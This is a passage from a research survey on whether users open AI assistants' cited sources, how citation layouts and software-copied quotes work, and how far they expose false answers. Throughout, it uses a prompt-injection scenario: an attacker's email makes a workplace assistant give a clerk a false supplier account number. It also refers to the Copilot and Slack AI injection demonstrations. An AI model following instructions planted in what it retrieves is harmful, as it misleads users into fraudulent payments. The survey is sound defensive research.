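*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in more detail. Participants installed software that logged the address and time of every page they visited. The log contained their search terms but not what Google had shown them, so the researchers ran each search again in April and saved any summary that appeared, along with the first three sources it cited. They worked out what each participant did after a search from the address of the next page.

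This method could understate how often people click on cited sources. Most summaries (88%) cited three or more sources, and someone who expanded the list and clicked on the fourth would count as having left for another site. Some searches that produced a summary in April may also have produced none in March, leaving no cited source to click. The method could also overstate the rate, because Pew credited a click to the summary whenever the same link also appeared in the ordinary results. But even if the method missed half of the clicks, the true rate would be only about 2%.

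People also clicked on an ordinary result less often when they saw a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without one) and ended their browsing session more often (26% compared with 16%). The kind of search could explain part of this, since Google summarised 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words. Both differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues fitted statistical models that accounted for the wording and length of the search and for each person's habits. For a short keyword search, the odds of clicking on a result were roughly half as high when a summary appeared, and the odds of ending the session were 1.6 times as high.

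These models did not cover clicks on the cited sources, so the 1% is a simple count with no controls. The researchers make no causal claim, because they did not decide who saw a summary. For a planted claim, though, the simple count is the more useful figure, because a false statement goes unchecked whether the summary discouraged people from clicking or they would never have clicked anyway. Some doubtful readers may have checked by clicking on an ordinary result instead, but people clicked on either kind of link in only about 9% of visits.

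### Chat answers, news searches and research reports

People may behave differently with a chat assistant, where the answer is longer and there is no list of ordinary results below it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, April 2026) reports a small study of nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Twelve undergraduates used each assistant to answer questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, or whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The researchers asked them to judge how accurate each answer was but did not mention the references.

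Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. The students were still satisfied, with average ratings mostly above 4 out of 5. Ouyang and Narechania call this a potential "trust gap", in which users accept an assistant's answers without validating them. But satisfaction ratings don't measure belief, and a student may have given a high rating to a clear answer that they already knew was right.

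The paper does not specify whether the rates are percentages of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in the researchers' separate count, so clicking on 12% of all references would mean opening more than one source per answer on average. If the students instead clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, they opened nothing for about seven answers out of eight. This second reading fits better with the researchers' conclusion that people rarely interact with references. People may click even less often in everyday use, because the students' task was to judge accuracy.

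The highest rate comes from The Washington Post, which in late 2024 added AI answers to its website's search for a randomly chosen group of readers. Each answer linked to up to five of the newspaper's articles. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed 24,683 of these readers' searches and found that 14.3% led directly to a cited article. This is many times Pew's rate, but people search a newspaper's website to find articles, so many probably clicked to read the story rather than to check the answer. The count also includes cited articles that readers opened from the ordinary results.

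Academic researchers are closer to professional users. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied the logs of Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools writes reports on scientific questions. Clicking a citation opens a card with an excerpt from the paper and a link to it. Users clicked through to at least one paper in 5.5% of the reports that a language model had rated high quality and 3.8% of those it had rated low quality.

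If people clicked mainly because they doubted the report, the worse reports should have had more clicks. Haddad and colleagues treat a click as a sign of success, because users who clicked were more likely to come back. The link rate leaves out people who read only the excerpt on the card, which may be all the checking they needed. Users also opened these excerpts more with experience, at a rate 27% higher on their fourth question than on their first.

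| Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary | Visits followed by a click on one of the first three cited sources | 1% |
| Research reports in Asta | Reports in which the user clicked on at least one link to a paper | 3.8% to 5.5% |
| ChatGPT, used by students | Clicks on references (the paper does not say as a share of what) | About 12% |
| Searches on The Washington Post's website | Searches followed directly by opening a cited article | 14.3% |

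The 9.8% checking rate in Ding and colleagues' trust experiment falls within this range, though checking there only required moving the mouse over a number. All of these rates are upper limits in one respect, because people can open a source without finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the answer.

### High-stakes questions and work email

The clerk has more reason to check than someone who wants to know why leaves change colour. A wrong account number could cost the company thousands, and the clerk may have to explain the payment afterwards. The source is also easy to open, because Copilot can display a cited email or file beside the conversation. Office workers often open documents for other reasons too, such as approving an invoice or replying to a message, and might notice a discrepancy then.

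Other things about office work discourage checking. A clerk who processes fifty invoices a day uses the assistant to avoid opening fifty files. A familiar file name may seem to need no checking, whereas an unknown website might make a reader curious. Someone who doubts a public fact can search for it elsewhere, but Harrow Paper's account number may appear in only two or three places in the company's records. Asta's users are the nearest comparison in these data, but they were reading about science, not paying suppliers. The clerk's rate could therefore be well above 12% or close to 1%.

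For health questions, the evidence on what assistants cite is better than the evidence on what people open. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, found an average of 44.2 citations in English-language answers about medication and 9.7 in answers about crisis resources. A few ChatGPT answers with very long lists raised the averages, and the median for each product was between 10 and 12. Even ten sources are a lot to read when deciding whether to take a medication, so a person with a high-stakes question may be more willing to check one source but still unable to check the whole answer.

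### What a reader would find in the source

Someone who does click will nearly always find that the source exists. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations from 613 people who had used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. They tested every link the assistants had cited and looked for missing pages in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They counted a missing page as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

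By this definition, the assistants invented about 1% to 2% of their citations, and Grok invented a smaller share. About another 10% could not be verified, for instance because the website blocked automated visitors, though many of those pages would probably open for a person. The 1% to 2% may be too high, because most of the ChatGPT links counted as invented came from its search engine, not from the model's memory. Those pages more likely existed once and disappeared before anyone archived them.

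The source is much less certain to support the claim. Amani and colleagues also used language models to split answers into single claims and compare each with the text of the web pages. The citation immediately after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the assistant and the test. A citation elsewhere in the answer supported some of the remaining claims, so a reader who opened only the nearest source would have missed that support.

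These figures are shares of all claims, including those with no citation directly after them, so they do not mean that more than half of the citations were wrong. Some pages may also have changed since the conversations, which go back as far as 2023. The researchers checked the automatic judgements against people's on only 30 examples, and the two agreed 93% of the time. Still, the results show that a reader who opens the nearest citation will often not find the claim there.

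For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Slack AI also omitted a source in PromptArmor's demonstration, when it repeated the attacker's message but cited only the user's own note. Such omissions are evidently common even when nobody is attacking the assistant. At least another 15% of claims had no support in any retrieved page. The model may have produced these from memory, and they were less accurate on average than the supported ones.

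*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reported low support rates for the first AI search engines as early as 2023, but those products have changed too much since then for the figures to describe today's assistants.

### Citing more often and answering correctly

In May 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that they found little sign that assistants with many citations are more accurate, so readers who don't open the sources probably can't judge accuracy by the number of citations. On each of fourteen days in February, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News articles in six languages, 2,100 questions in total, and put them to six models with web search.

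| Model | Answers with at least one citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

GPT-5 cited a source almost every time but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and came third. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy is 0.31 (p = 0.54). With only six models, the study could easily have missed a real relationship, and all six have since been superseded. It also compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether a given model is more accurate when it cites a source.

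Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 32.7% of them, the answering model had found a source on the right subject that gave different details, and had repeated those details accurately. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but models relied on English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%. A reader who opened one of those sources would have found the model's answer there and had no reason to doubt it. The answering model had found the right source and misread it in only 3.3% of the wrong answers, and this is the kind of mistake that opening the source exposes most clearly.

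So a wrong answer can match its source even without an attacker, just as the false account number matches the attacker's email in the clerk's case. The source may also have been written to deceive. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four assistants about 100 claims on subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine. About 15% of GPT-5's conversations cited at least one disinformation site, compared with 3.5% of Perplexity's.

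GPT-5 gave an average of 20 sources per conversation, however, and only about 2% of those with a credibility rating were unreliable. A reader who opened one at random would most likely have found a respectable page. This is reassuring overall but helps little with a particular planted claim, because the reader has to open the specific source behind it. A citation to a disinformation site also does not prove that the assistant presented the site's claims as true, since it may cite a false story to correct it.

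### Why a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack

If the clerk opens the supplier file after a laundering attack, the number the assistant gave should be missing. But if ordinary answers also often fail to match their sources, most of the mismatches people discover will be innocent.

The more often an assistant miscites by accident, the less likely it is that a given wrong citation comes from an attack. Suppose an attacker has laundered 100 of 100,000 cited answers, and none of those 100 match their cited source. If 20% of the other answers don't match either, there will be 19,980 accidental mismatches, and only about one mismatch in 200 will come from the attack. If only 1% of the other answers failed to match, the share would rise to about one in eleven. These rates are illustrative, because the audits do not measure accidental mismatches in a company's own files.

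A mismatch is weak evidence when the claim is merely missing from the source, because assistants summarise loosely, combine several pages and put citations in the wrong place. A direct contradiction over a precise fact is stronger evidence. A model is unlikely to change an account number ending in 4417 to one ending in 9082 by accident, though it might take the second number from another supplier's file. A security team that investigated only contradictions in payment details, passwords and web addresses would have far fewer innocent cases to examine.

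Any mismatch between an answer and its source is reason enough for the clerk not to pay, but someone who has seen the assistant miscite a dozen harmless answers will probably not report the next one. More accurate citations would therefore help expose attacks, even if they did not prevent them, because each remaining mismatch would deserve more attention.

### How many people would notice a planted claim

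The opening rates limit how many people can notice a problem by checking a cited source. Suppose 1,000 people each see a planted claim once, and half of those who open the source recognise that something is wrong. That proportion is an assumption.

At Pew's opening rate of 1%, ten people would open the source and five would be alerted. At the 12% that Ouyang and Narechania measured for ChatGPT, treated as a share of answers, 120 people would open it and 60 would be alerted. The citation would not alert the other 995 people in the first case or the other 940 in the second. The table shows how these numbers change with the assumption.

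| Share of openers who recognise the problem | People alerted if 1% open the source | People alerted if 12% open the source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 12 |
| 25% | 2 or 3 | 30 |
| 50% | 5 | 60 |
| 75% | 7 or 8 | 90 |
| 100% | 10 | 120 |

Even if everyone who opened the source recognised the problem, at least 880 of the 1,000 people would not be alerted. Raising the share of people who open the source from 1% to 12% multiplies the number alerted by twelve, while raising the share of openers who recognise the problem from half to all only doubles it. Making the source clearer once it is open therefore has a limited effect unless the interface also gets more people to open it or shows them the evidence without a click.

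The right row of the table depends on the attack. If the assistant credits the false account number to the genuine supplier file, anyone who compares the digits will see the problem, so recognition could be well above half. If it cites the attacker's own email, the number matches and only the sender's details could reveal the fraud, so recognition might be closer to 10%. Hidden text makes the result harder to predict, because readers who open the email will not see the claim in it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, only 37% of the people who clicked on a source got the right answer when the assistant was wrong, and some of them would have got it right anyway, so half may be too high for an average reader.

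The calculation also assumes that people are no more likely to open the source of a planted claim than any other source. If the claim is surprising, such as a sudden change of bank, more people may open its source. A competent attacker would therefore try to make the claim seem routine.

Even if few people open the sources, a false claim may still be exposed when many people in a company see it. If half of those who open the source recognise the problem, the first person to notice it would on average be the 200th to see the claim at an opening rate of 1%, and about the 17th at 12%. If that person reported it, the company could remove the email before it misled anyone else. This gives some protection against a false statement in a document the whole staff uses, provided the person takes it for an attack and not another of the assistant's mistakes.

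A fraudulent invoice email usually goes to only a few people. If ten clerks saw the false account number, the chance that at least one would be alerted would be about 5% at the lower opening rate and 46% at the higher one. If only the clerk who pays Harrow Paper saw it, the chance would be between 0.5% and 6%.

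## Hover cards, sidebars and expandable evidence: experiments on citation layout

If few people open sources, a designer can show part of the source on the screen where people are already reading. Copilot's side pane and NotebookLM's pop-up quotes do this. Since late 2025, researchers have compared several such layouts and found that layout greatly affects how much people look at sources, but the evidence that it changes what people believe is weaker.

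### Four layouts and a version without sources

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 Americans to write an essay of at least 50 words with help from a chat assistant that searched the web. Each participant wrote about one of three proposals: universal health care, stricter regulation of social media to curb misinformation, or clinical use of germline gene editing (changes to human DNA that later generations inherit). The researchers asked participants to exchange at least four messages with the assistant.

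He and Liu randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the assistant. One used sources but didn't display them. The other four displayed each source's title, web domain and a short extract, but in different places. The collapsible list kept the sources behind a button at the top of the answer. The hover card displayed them when the mouse rested on a citation. The footer listed them all beneath each answer, and the aligned sidebar placed each source beside the answer, level with its citation. The researchers counted hovers and clicks. Participants rated the assistant after the task, and rated their knowledge of the topic, their interest in it and their agreement with the proposal before and after the task.

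The following month, He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, reported results from 372 people who had used the same four layouts to write about the same three proposals. The two experiments almost certainly had different participants, since the 2025 sample had 195 men and 199 women, each paid $3, while the 2026 sample had 183 men and 190 women (one more than the stated total), each paid $4. The rules also differed. In 2026, participants first watched a video on how to open and check sources, and they had to cite at least four different sources. The 2026 paper has no results for a group without sources, so only the 2025 experiment can show whether displaying sources made a difference.

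### More looking, few sources opened

| Layout | Average hovers on source cards, 2025 | Average number of times a participant opened a source, 2026 | The same, per message exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 3.8 | 4.48 | 0.93 |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Footer | 26.7 | 2.23 | 0.47 |
| Aligned sidebar | 24.0 | 2.61 | 0.53 |

The two layouts that kept sources in view had about five times as many hovers as the others. But as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, a hover is weak evidence of reading, and people could also read a sidebar card without hovering over it.

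Participants seldom opened the full text. In 2026 they opened fewer than one source per message in every layout, although the assistant displayed about 26 citations in a typical session. Average total reading time ranged from 23 seconds with the hover card to 69 seconds with the collapsible list, in sessions that lasted about 23 minutes.

In both experiments, people opened the most sources with the collapsible list and the fewest with the hover card. The 2025 averages for the whole session were 0.85 clicks per person with the list and 0.32 with the hover card. He and Liu suggest that people who can preview a source feel less need to open it. A preview may therefore replace some visits to the original. Its title and extract normally come from whoever wrote the source.

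People also cited sources they had only previewed. In 2026, participants with hover cards put an average of 5.4 citations in their essays but opened sources only 1.2 times. Because everyone had to cite at least four sources, at least two thirds of this group must have cited something they never opened. An office worker who cited sources this way could copy a planted claim into a company report, and colleagues would take the citation as a sign that someone had read the source.

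The instructions may matter more than the layout. The hover card was the worst layout for opening sources in the 2026 experiment, but it still did better than the best layout in the 2025 one. The participants, the video and the citation rule all differed, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that people open more sources when their task requires them to use some.

Layout did affect when people consulted sources. After writing, participants with the sidebar turned to the sources next 52% of the time, compared with 32% for those with the collapsible list. Participants with the hover card more often added a citation and went straight back to writing. Those with the footer cited much less after the fourth message, which He and Liu attribute to the effort of scrolling back to earlier answers.

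He and Liu also had a language model, GPT-5.1, score the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the collapsible list when the assistant gave few citations, but higher when it gave many. By the paper's rounded estimates, the two layouts have equal overall scores at about 18 citations. The scores measure how well an essay combines and weighs sources, so an essay could score highly while repeating a planted claim.

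The 2026 experiment found no significant effect of layout on trust, perceived transparency or confidence. He and Liu conclude that designers can make sources more prominent without losing users' trust, even if the layout is somewhat less convenient. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest change, but it gives designers no reason to hide sources.

### The sidebar and agreement

In the 2025 experiment, only the sidebar layout significantly raised agreement with the proposal compared with the version without sources. People who wrote about universal health care with the sidebar, for instance, tended to move further towards supporting it.

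If this effect is real, a layout meant to help people check an answer can also make the answer more persuasive. Most participants never opened a source, so any effect of the sidebar probably came from the titles, domains and extracts. When an attacker controls the source, the attacker writes both the title and the text that the extract is taken from. The clerk would see "Harrow Paper: updated bank details" beside the answer, above an extract giving the account number ending in 9082. The card would seem to confirm the answer, although both came from the same email.

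The statistical evidence for the effect is weak. It comes from a regression that estimates each layout's effect separately and lets it vary with the number of citations. The sidebar's coefficient was 1.89 (p < 0.05) in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a higher rating. The hover card's was −1.83, nearly as large in the opposite direction, but it was not significant. When estimates are this imprecise, one significant result among several could be chance.

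The 1.89 also appears to be the estimated effect for a session with no citations. The estimate falls by 0.06 with each citation, though this decline was not statistically significant. At about 27 citations, the number sidebar users saw in 2026, it would be 1.89 − (27 × 0.06), or about 0.3. The regression also adjusts for hovers and clicks, which the layout itself changes, so it may not capture the layout's full effect. He and Liu also asked about agreement before the task in 2026, but their main results do not report whether it changed. The sidebar's persuasive effect is therefore plausible and worth testing again, but not established.

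### Attribution Gradients

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues), which appeared in November 2026 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, tested a more ambitious design. Readers move from a citation to the whole document in small steps, each showing a little more evidence, instead of in one jump. The researchers built the design for OpenSciLM, a system that answers scientific questions from published papers.

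| Step | What the reader sees | What produces it | What a hostile source might influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A cited sentence, split into separate claims | GPT-5.1 | The claims, if it has already influenced the answer |
| Overview | Coloured bars that count supporting and contradicting passages | GPT-5.1 labels the passages | The labels on its own passages |
| Excerpts | The passages themselves | GPT-5.1 selects and copies them | Which of its passages appear, and their wording |
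| Original | The PDF, open at the highlighted passage | Software | Only its own document, and which passage in it the software highlights |
| Explanation | A note on how the passage relates to the claim | GPT-5.1 | The note on its own passages |

The last column is an inference from the design, because the researchers did not test any attacks. If a passage relies on another paper, the reader can also expand it to see excerpts from that paper, which GPT-5.1 selects too.

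The model writes or chooses nearly everything the reader sees before opening the PDF, which is the only view that shows the source without the model rewriting it. An instruction hidden in a source could make the model label a contradiction as support or write a reassuring explanation. Even without an attacker, the model sometimes failed to copy excerpts exactly.

The published prompt limits the damage by asking the model to examine one paper at a time, so text in a hostile document should not reach the model while it reads a genuine one. The design also draws evidence for each sentence from every source the answer cites, not just those attached to that sentence. Suppose the clerk's assistant used this method and answered "9082", citing both the attacker's email and the supplier file. The email would appear as support, but the supplier file, which gives 4417, should appear in red as a contradiction.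 If the answer cited only the email, the clerk would see no contradiction unless the software also examined sources that the search returned but the answer did not cite.

### The Attribution Gradients user study

Fifteen students who had experience reading scientific papers took part in the study. They spent ten minutes examining the evidence for one claim with Attribution Gradients and ten minutes on another claim with ChatDOC, a chat tool for asking questions about documents. The claims were about how recommendation algorithms affect people's preferences and how ChatGPT affects the diversity of people's ideas. Participants then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A PhD student from outside the team graded the rewritten claims without knowing which tool the participant had used.

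| What the grader judged | Attribution Gradients | ChatDOC |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Factual correctness | 4.13 | 3.07 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Specificity of the evidence | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Precision about the effect | 3.93 | 2.60 |
| Amount of evidence | 3.33 | 2.60 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Participants also recognised more of the evidence afterwards, answering 51% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 17% after using ChatDOC. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that this memory test favoured their design, because they chose the questions from the evidence it displayed.

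Participants opened passages in the original papers a median of 20 times in ten minutes, far above the averages in He and Liu's experiments. But they were graduate and medical students whose whole task was to examine evidence. Even so, all 15 filtered the list for passages that directly supported the claim, but only 7 filtered it for passages that directly contradicted it, which are the ones a reader looking for a planted claim would need most.

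The study tested all parts of the design together, so it can't show which part helped. It also provides little evidence about use in a company, because the researchers prepared the documents in advance, looked up some references by hand, and describe the system as too slow for existing answer engines. They asked participants how strongly the evidence justified each claim, which is the study's closest measure of whether people can detect a false claim, but they don't include the results in their main findings.

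### Evidence boxes

A simpler design puts the evidence in boxes that open on the same page. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people, who each saw eight claims, such as one about a satanic hotel opening in Texas. For each claim, an AI system gave a true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and participants could open two boxes with extracts from the evidence. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims.

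Most participants (64%) opened both boxes for every claim, and only three never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' online experiment, people clicked on sources 26% of the time. Some of the difference probably came from having the evidence on the same page, but the task also encouraged checking, because participants were playing the part of someone who publishes fact-checks.

Opening the evidence did not reliably protect participants from errors. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Every participant could open the evidence boxes, so the experiment does not show whether the boxes improved these decisions.

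Some participants saw a paragraph that the model had written about its verdict or its certainty, and others saw only the verdict and the percentage. Of those without a written explanation, 83% opened every box, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. But they were not significantly better at rejecting wrong verdicts, which all the groups accepted at similar rates, between 32% and 39%.

*Show me the evidence* did not show participants the names of the sources. Many participants wanted them, and some tried to judge a source's reliability from its style or its use of statistics. An attacker can easily add convincing statistics. The instructions, reprinted in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also told participants to "assume that all evidence documents are reasonably reliable". A clerk who gets an email from a stranger can't make that assumption.

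*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares different kinds of supporting information more directly. Participants used them to judge AI answers about articles on wildlife conservation. Those who saw retrieved passages judged the answers about as well as those who had the full article, and did so faster. Explanations written by the model increased overreliance and reduced accuracy. These results favour showing the source's own words. However, Attribution Gradients placed the model's explanations beside the original passage, which may make them less misleading.

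### Source labels without access to the evidence

Most products show much less than an evidence box. In October 2026, *When Should I Trust This?* reported an experiment on factuality indicators, which are labels meant to help people judge whether an answer is true. Each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a blood pressure drug. The answer had source icons, a confidence rating in one of three formats, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or no indicator. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose for the drug that was five times too high.

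Participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy. Answers with source icons alone averaged 3.79, but after correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any two indicators, or between any indicator and none. Among participants who saw some statement of confidence, a high confidence rating raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, about as much as the answer being right. An attacker who made an assistant sound confident might therefore gain as much credibility as a correct answer does.

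The experiment used screenshots, so participants had no sources to open. The labels alone had little effect on first impressions, but the experiment couldn't test whether they would prompt people to check the evidence. In interviews with eight people for the same project, participants preferred to see excerpts from the source because these took less effort to check.

### Layout and planted claims

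Researchers have shown that layout changes how much people look at sources, when they consult them and how they add them to their own writing. It may also change how much they agree with a proposal. But none of these experiments tested whether layout helps people detect a planted claim. He and Liu used whatever sources a web search returned, Kambhamettu and colleagues used scientific papers, and Warren and colleagues told participants to treat the evidence as reliable. In the screenshot experiment, participants had no evidence they could inspect for the wrong answers.

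Looking at sources more often could help or harm the clerk, depending on the attack and on the text the layout displays. If the assistant gives the number 9082 but cites the supplier file, a sidebar could expose the fraud without a click by displaying the line with 4417. A card with only the file's title and opening sentence would put a trusted name beside the false number without showing the contradiction. If the assistant cites the attacker's email, the extract will match the answer in every layout.

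Researchers could test this with few changes to He and Liu's method. They could plant one false source among the search results and ask participants afterwards which claims they doubted and why. Some participants would need to see only genuine sources, because otherwise a layout that made people doubt everything would seem to help them spot false claims.

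## Quotes copied by software instead of written by the model

A model produced the excerpts in Attribution Gradients and sometimes failed to copy them exactly. If software copies the passage instead, as on Anthropic's platform, the model cannot alter or invent the quoted words, even if an attacker steers it. But the model still chooses which passage to quote and writes the sentence beside it.

### How accurately models type quotes

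In February 2025 the BBC examined 62 chatbot answers that quoted its articles. It found eight quotes that the chatbots had altered or that did not appear on the cited page, according to Press Gazette.

The best models now copy almost perfectly when given the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models sections of four clinical guidelines and asked them 222 questions. The models had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim, and software searched the cited section for each quote, allowing for small formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle. For eleven models, at least 94% of quotes passed, and all 682 from Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the source character for character. The other three, all small models, had pass rates between 66% and 79%. Models do worse from memory. In *GRACE* (2026), a study of questions about Canadian law,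 two small models produced many more untraceable quotes without the statute's text.

Zhang and colleagues' test had no attacker. An email like the one Bargury's team sent to Copilot could instruct the model to type "Harrow Paper's account number ends in 9082" and present it as a quote from the supplier file. A model that normally copies perfectly would still type the false quote if it followed the instruction. Software could catch this by searching the file for the quoted words and displaying the quote only if they appear there. Other designs never display the model's version of a quote.

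### Anthropic's Citations feature

Anthropic launched Citations in January 2025 for developers who build on Claude. Developers send each document as a separate item, with an optional title and background note. Software divides plain text and PDFs into sentences, which are the smallest units Claude can cite. Developers who want different units, such as one for each row of a table, can divide the document themselves.

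Each pointer Claude outputs covers one or more consecutive sentences, which software then copies. The developer receives the answer in pieces, each with its citations, if any. A citation contains the copied passage, its position in the document, and the document's title and number in the list. In Anthropic's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The citation for the colour of the grass covers characters 0 to 20, which are the first sentence and the space after it.

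According to the May 2026 guide, this process guaranteed valid pointers. The November 2026 version describes the same process but omits the guarantee. Anthropic's sample code still states that the feature will not return a citation to a document or location that the developer did not provide.

Claude may also give no citation, so the current guide tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has one. Claude also cannot quote a scanned PDF with no extractable text, such as a scanned letter from Harrow's bank.

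The evidence on how well Claude selects passages is mixed. Anthropic (2025) reported that in internal tests, Citations improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most developers' own methods. *SelfCite* (2025) compared Citations, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its own method on a much smaller model. Citations did better on one dataset, worse on two and about the same on the others.

A passage can also lose its context when software cuts it out. In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, Willison (2025) tried the feature on one of his own articles. One quote began "I'm relieved that this has changed completely", without the earlier text that explained what "this" was.

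### Deterministic quoting and symbolic references

Willison traces the idea to deterministic quoting, which Matt Yeung of the medical device design company Invetech described in April 2024. Software gives each paragraph-sized passage a unique reference. The model writes a quote along with its reference, but software discards the model's wording, looks up the reference and inserts the stored passage. If the reference matches nothing, the quote is invalid. The screen shows the inserted text in a blue box.

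In a test on 60 questions, every quote in a blue box was exact. Errors in the model's own prose fell from 12% of answers to 2%, a difference of only about six answers. Of the quotes, 92% were relevant, compared with 90% for the ordinary system, a difference of about one answer. Yeung warns that the model can still choose an irrelevant passage or write something false outside the box.

Symbolic references apply the same principle to single values. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, in which the model receives a table of data and writes a field's name wherever a value belongs, and software then fills in the values. An assistant connected to the company's supplier records would write "Harrow Paper's account number is [supplier.account]", and software would insert the number. Readers can hover over a value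 to see which field it came from.

The researchers checked these references in summaries of basketball games, and more than 99% pointed to the right field. They also tried writing the summary normally and matching its numbers to the table afterwards, but only 35% to 46% of those matches were correct. Matching is unreliable because two fields can contain the same value. Recording a value's source when software inserts it is therefore much easier than working out the source later.

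Sixty people then checked summaries with and without the references. The researchers had put an error in some summaries by swapping one reference for another with a similar value. People worked 20% faster with the references and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding errors. Quicker checking would still help a clerk with fifty invoices to process. But the extra confidence is a concern, as it was in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because it came without extra accuracy.

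SymGen could protect the clerk in a way that a quote cannot, because software would insert the account number into the answer. If the only account field came from the supplier records, an email could not change its value. The attacker would have to make the model type 9082 as ordinary text, which SymGen allows, and the clerk could catch this only by noticing that the number had no reference. The method also assumes the data are trustworthy, so it would not help if someone had already changed the supplier record.

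### Restricting or correcting what the model types

GopherCite, a DeepMind system from 2022, was an early system that guaranteed exact quotes while the model still wrote them. After brief training, the largest model copied quotes exactly about 75% of the time. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system prevented the remaining errors. Once the model began a quote, it could write only words that continued a passage in the source.

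In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) compared a similar restriction with a method that corrects the quote afterwards. In the second method, the model writes a quote and software replaces it with the most similar passage in the cited document, if enough of the words match. They measured similarity as the number of distinct words the quote and passage share, divided by the number of distinct words across both, and found that a threshold of 0.7 worked best.

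Suppose the model types "Harrow Paper's account number ends in 9082" as a quote from the supplier file, but the sentence in the file ends in 4417. The two sentences share six of the eight distinct words across both, a similarity of 0.75, so software would replace the false quote with the sentence from the file. The clerk would then see 4417 in the quote and 9082 in the answer.

The researchers also scored how closely each quote matched the evidence marked in the source, with 100 as a perfect match.

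| Model and question set | Model types freely | Software restricts the words | Software corrects the quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general facts | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, biomedical | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, 32 expert fields | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, general facts | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, biomedical | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 32 expert fields | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

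Both methods improved the match in five of the six cases, but most scores stayed low. With Qwen, the exact quotes also resembled the claims less than the freely typed ones did. This may be because a model typing a quote can adjust it to fit its claim, which would make a false quote more convincing than a real one.

Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, present a system that answers questions about research papers only with passages copied from them. Because the system writes no sentences of its own, an attacker could not make it add a false one beside a genuine quote, but it could still return the attacker's sentence as the answer. It also often selects different words from those a person would. On 100 question-passage pairs, the best model scored 53.6 out of 100 for matching the words that human annotators had highlighted. The score combines the share of the model's selected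 words that were highlighted with the share of highlighted words that it selected. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators' choices were partly subjective.

### What an exact quote guarantees

Software that copies a quote or enforces its wording guarantees that the quoted words appear in the text the developer stored under the source's name.

Even this limited guarantee would have blocked part of the Copilot attack, in which Bargury's team disguised their email as an extract from a real document. If the assistant had used Citations with each email as a separate document, any quote from that email would still have had the email's number and title, because the software identifies documents by their position in the developer's list. If the developer had combined ten emails into one document, the citation would have identified only the combined document.

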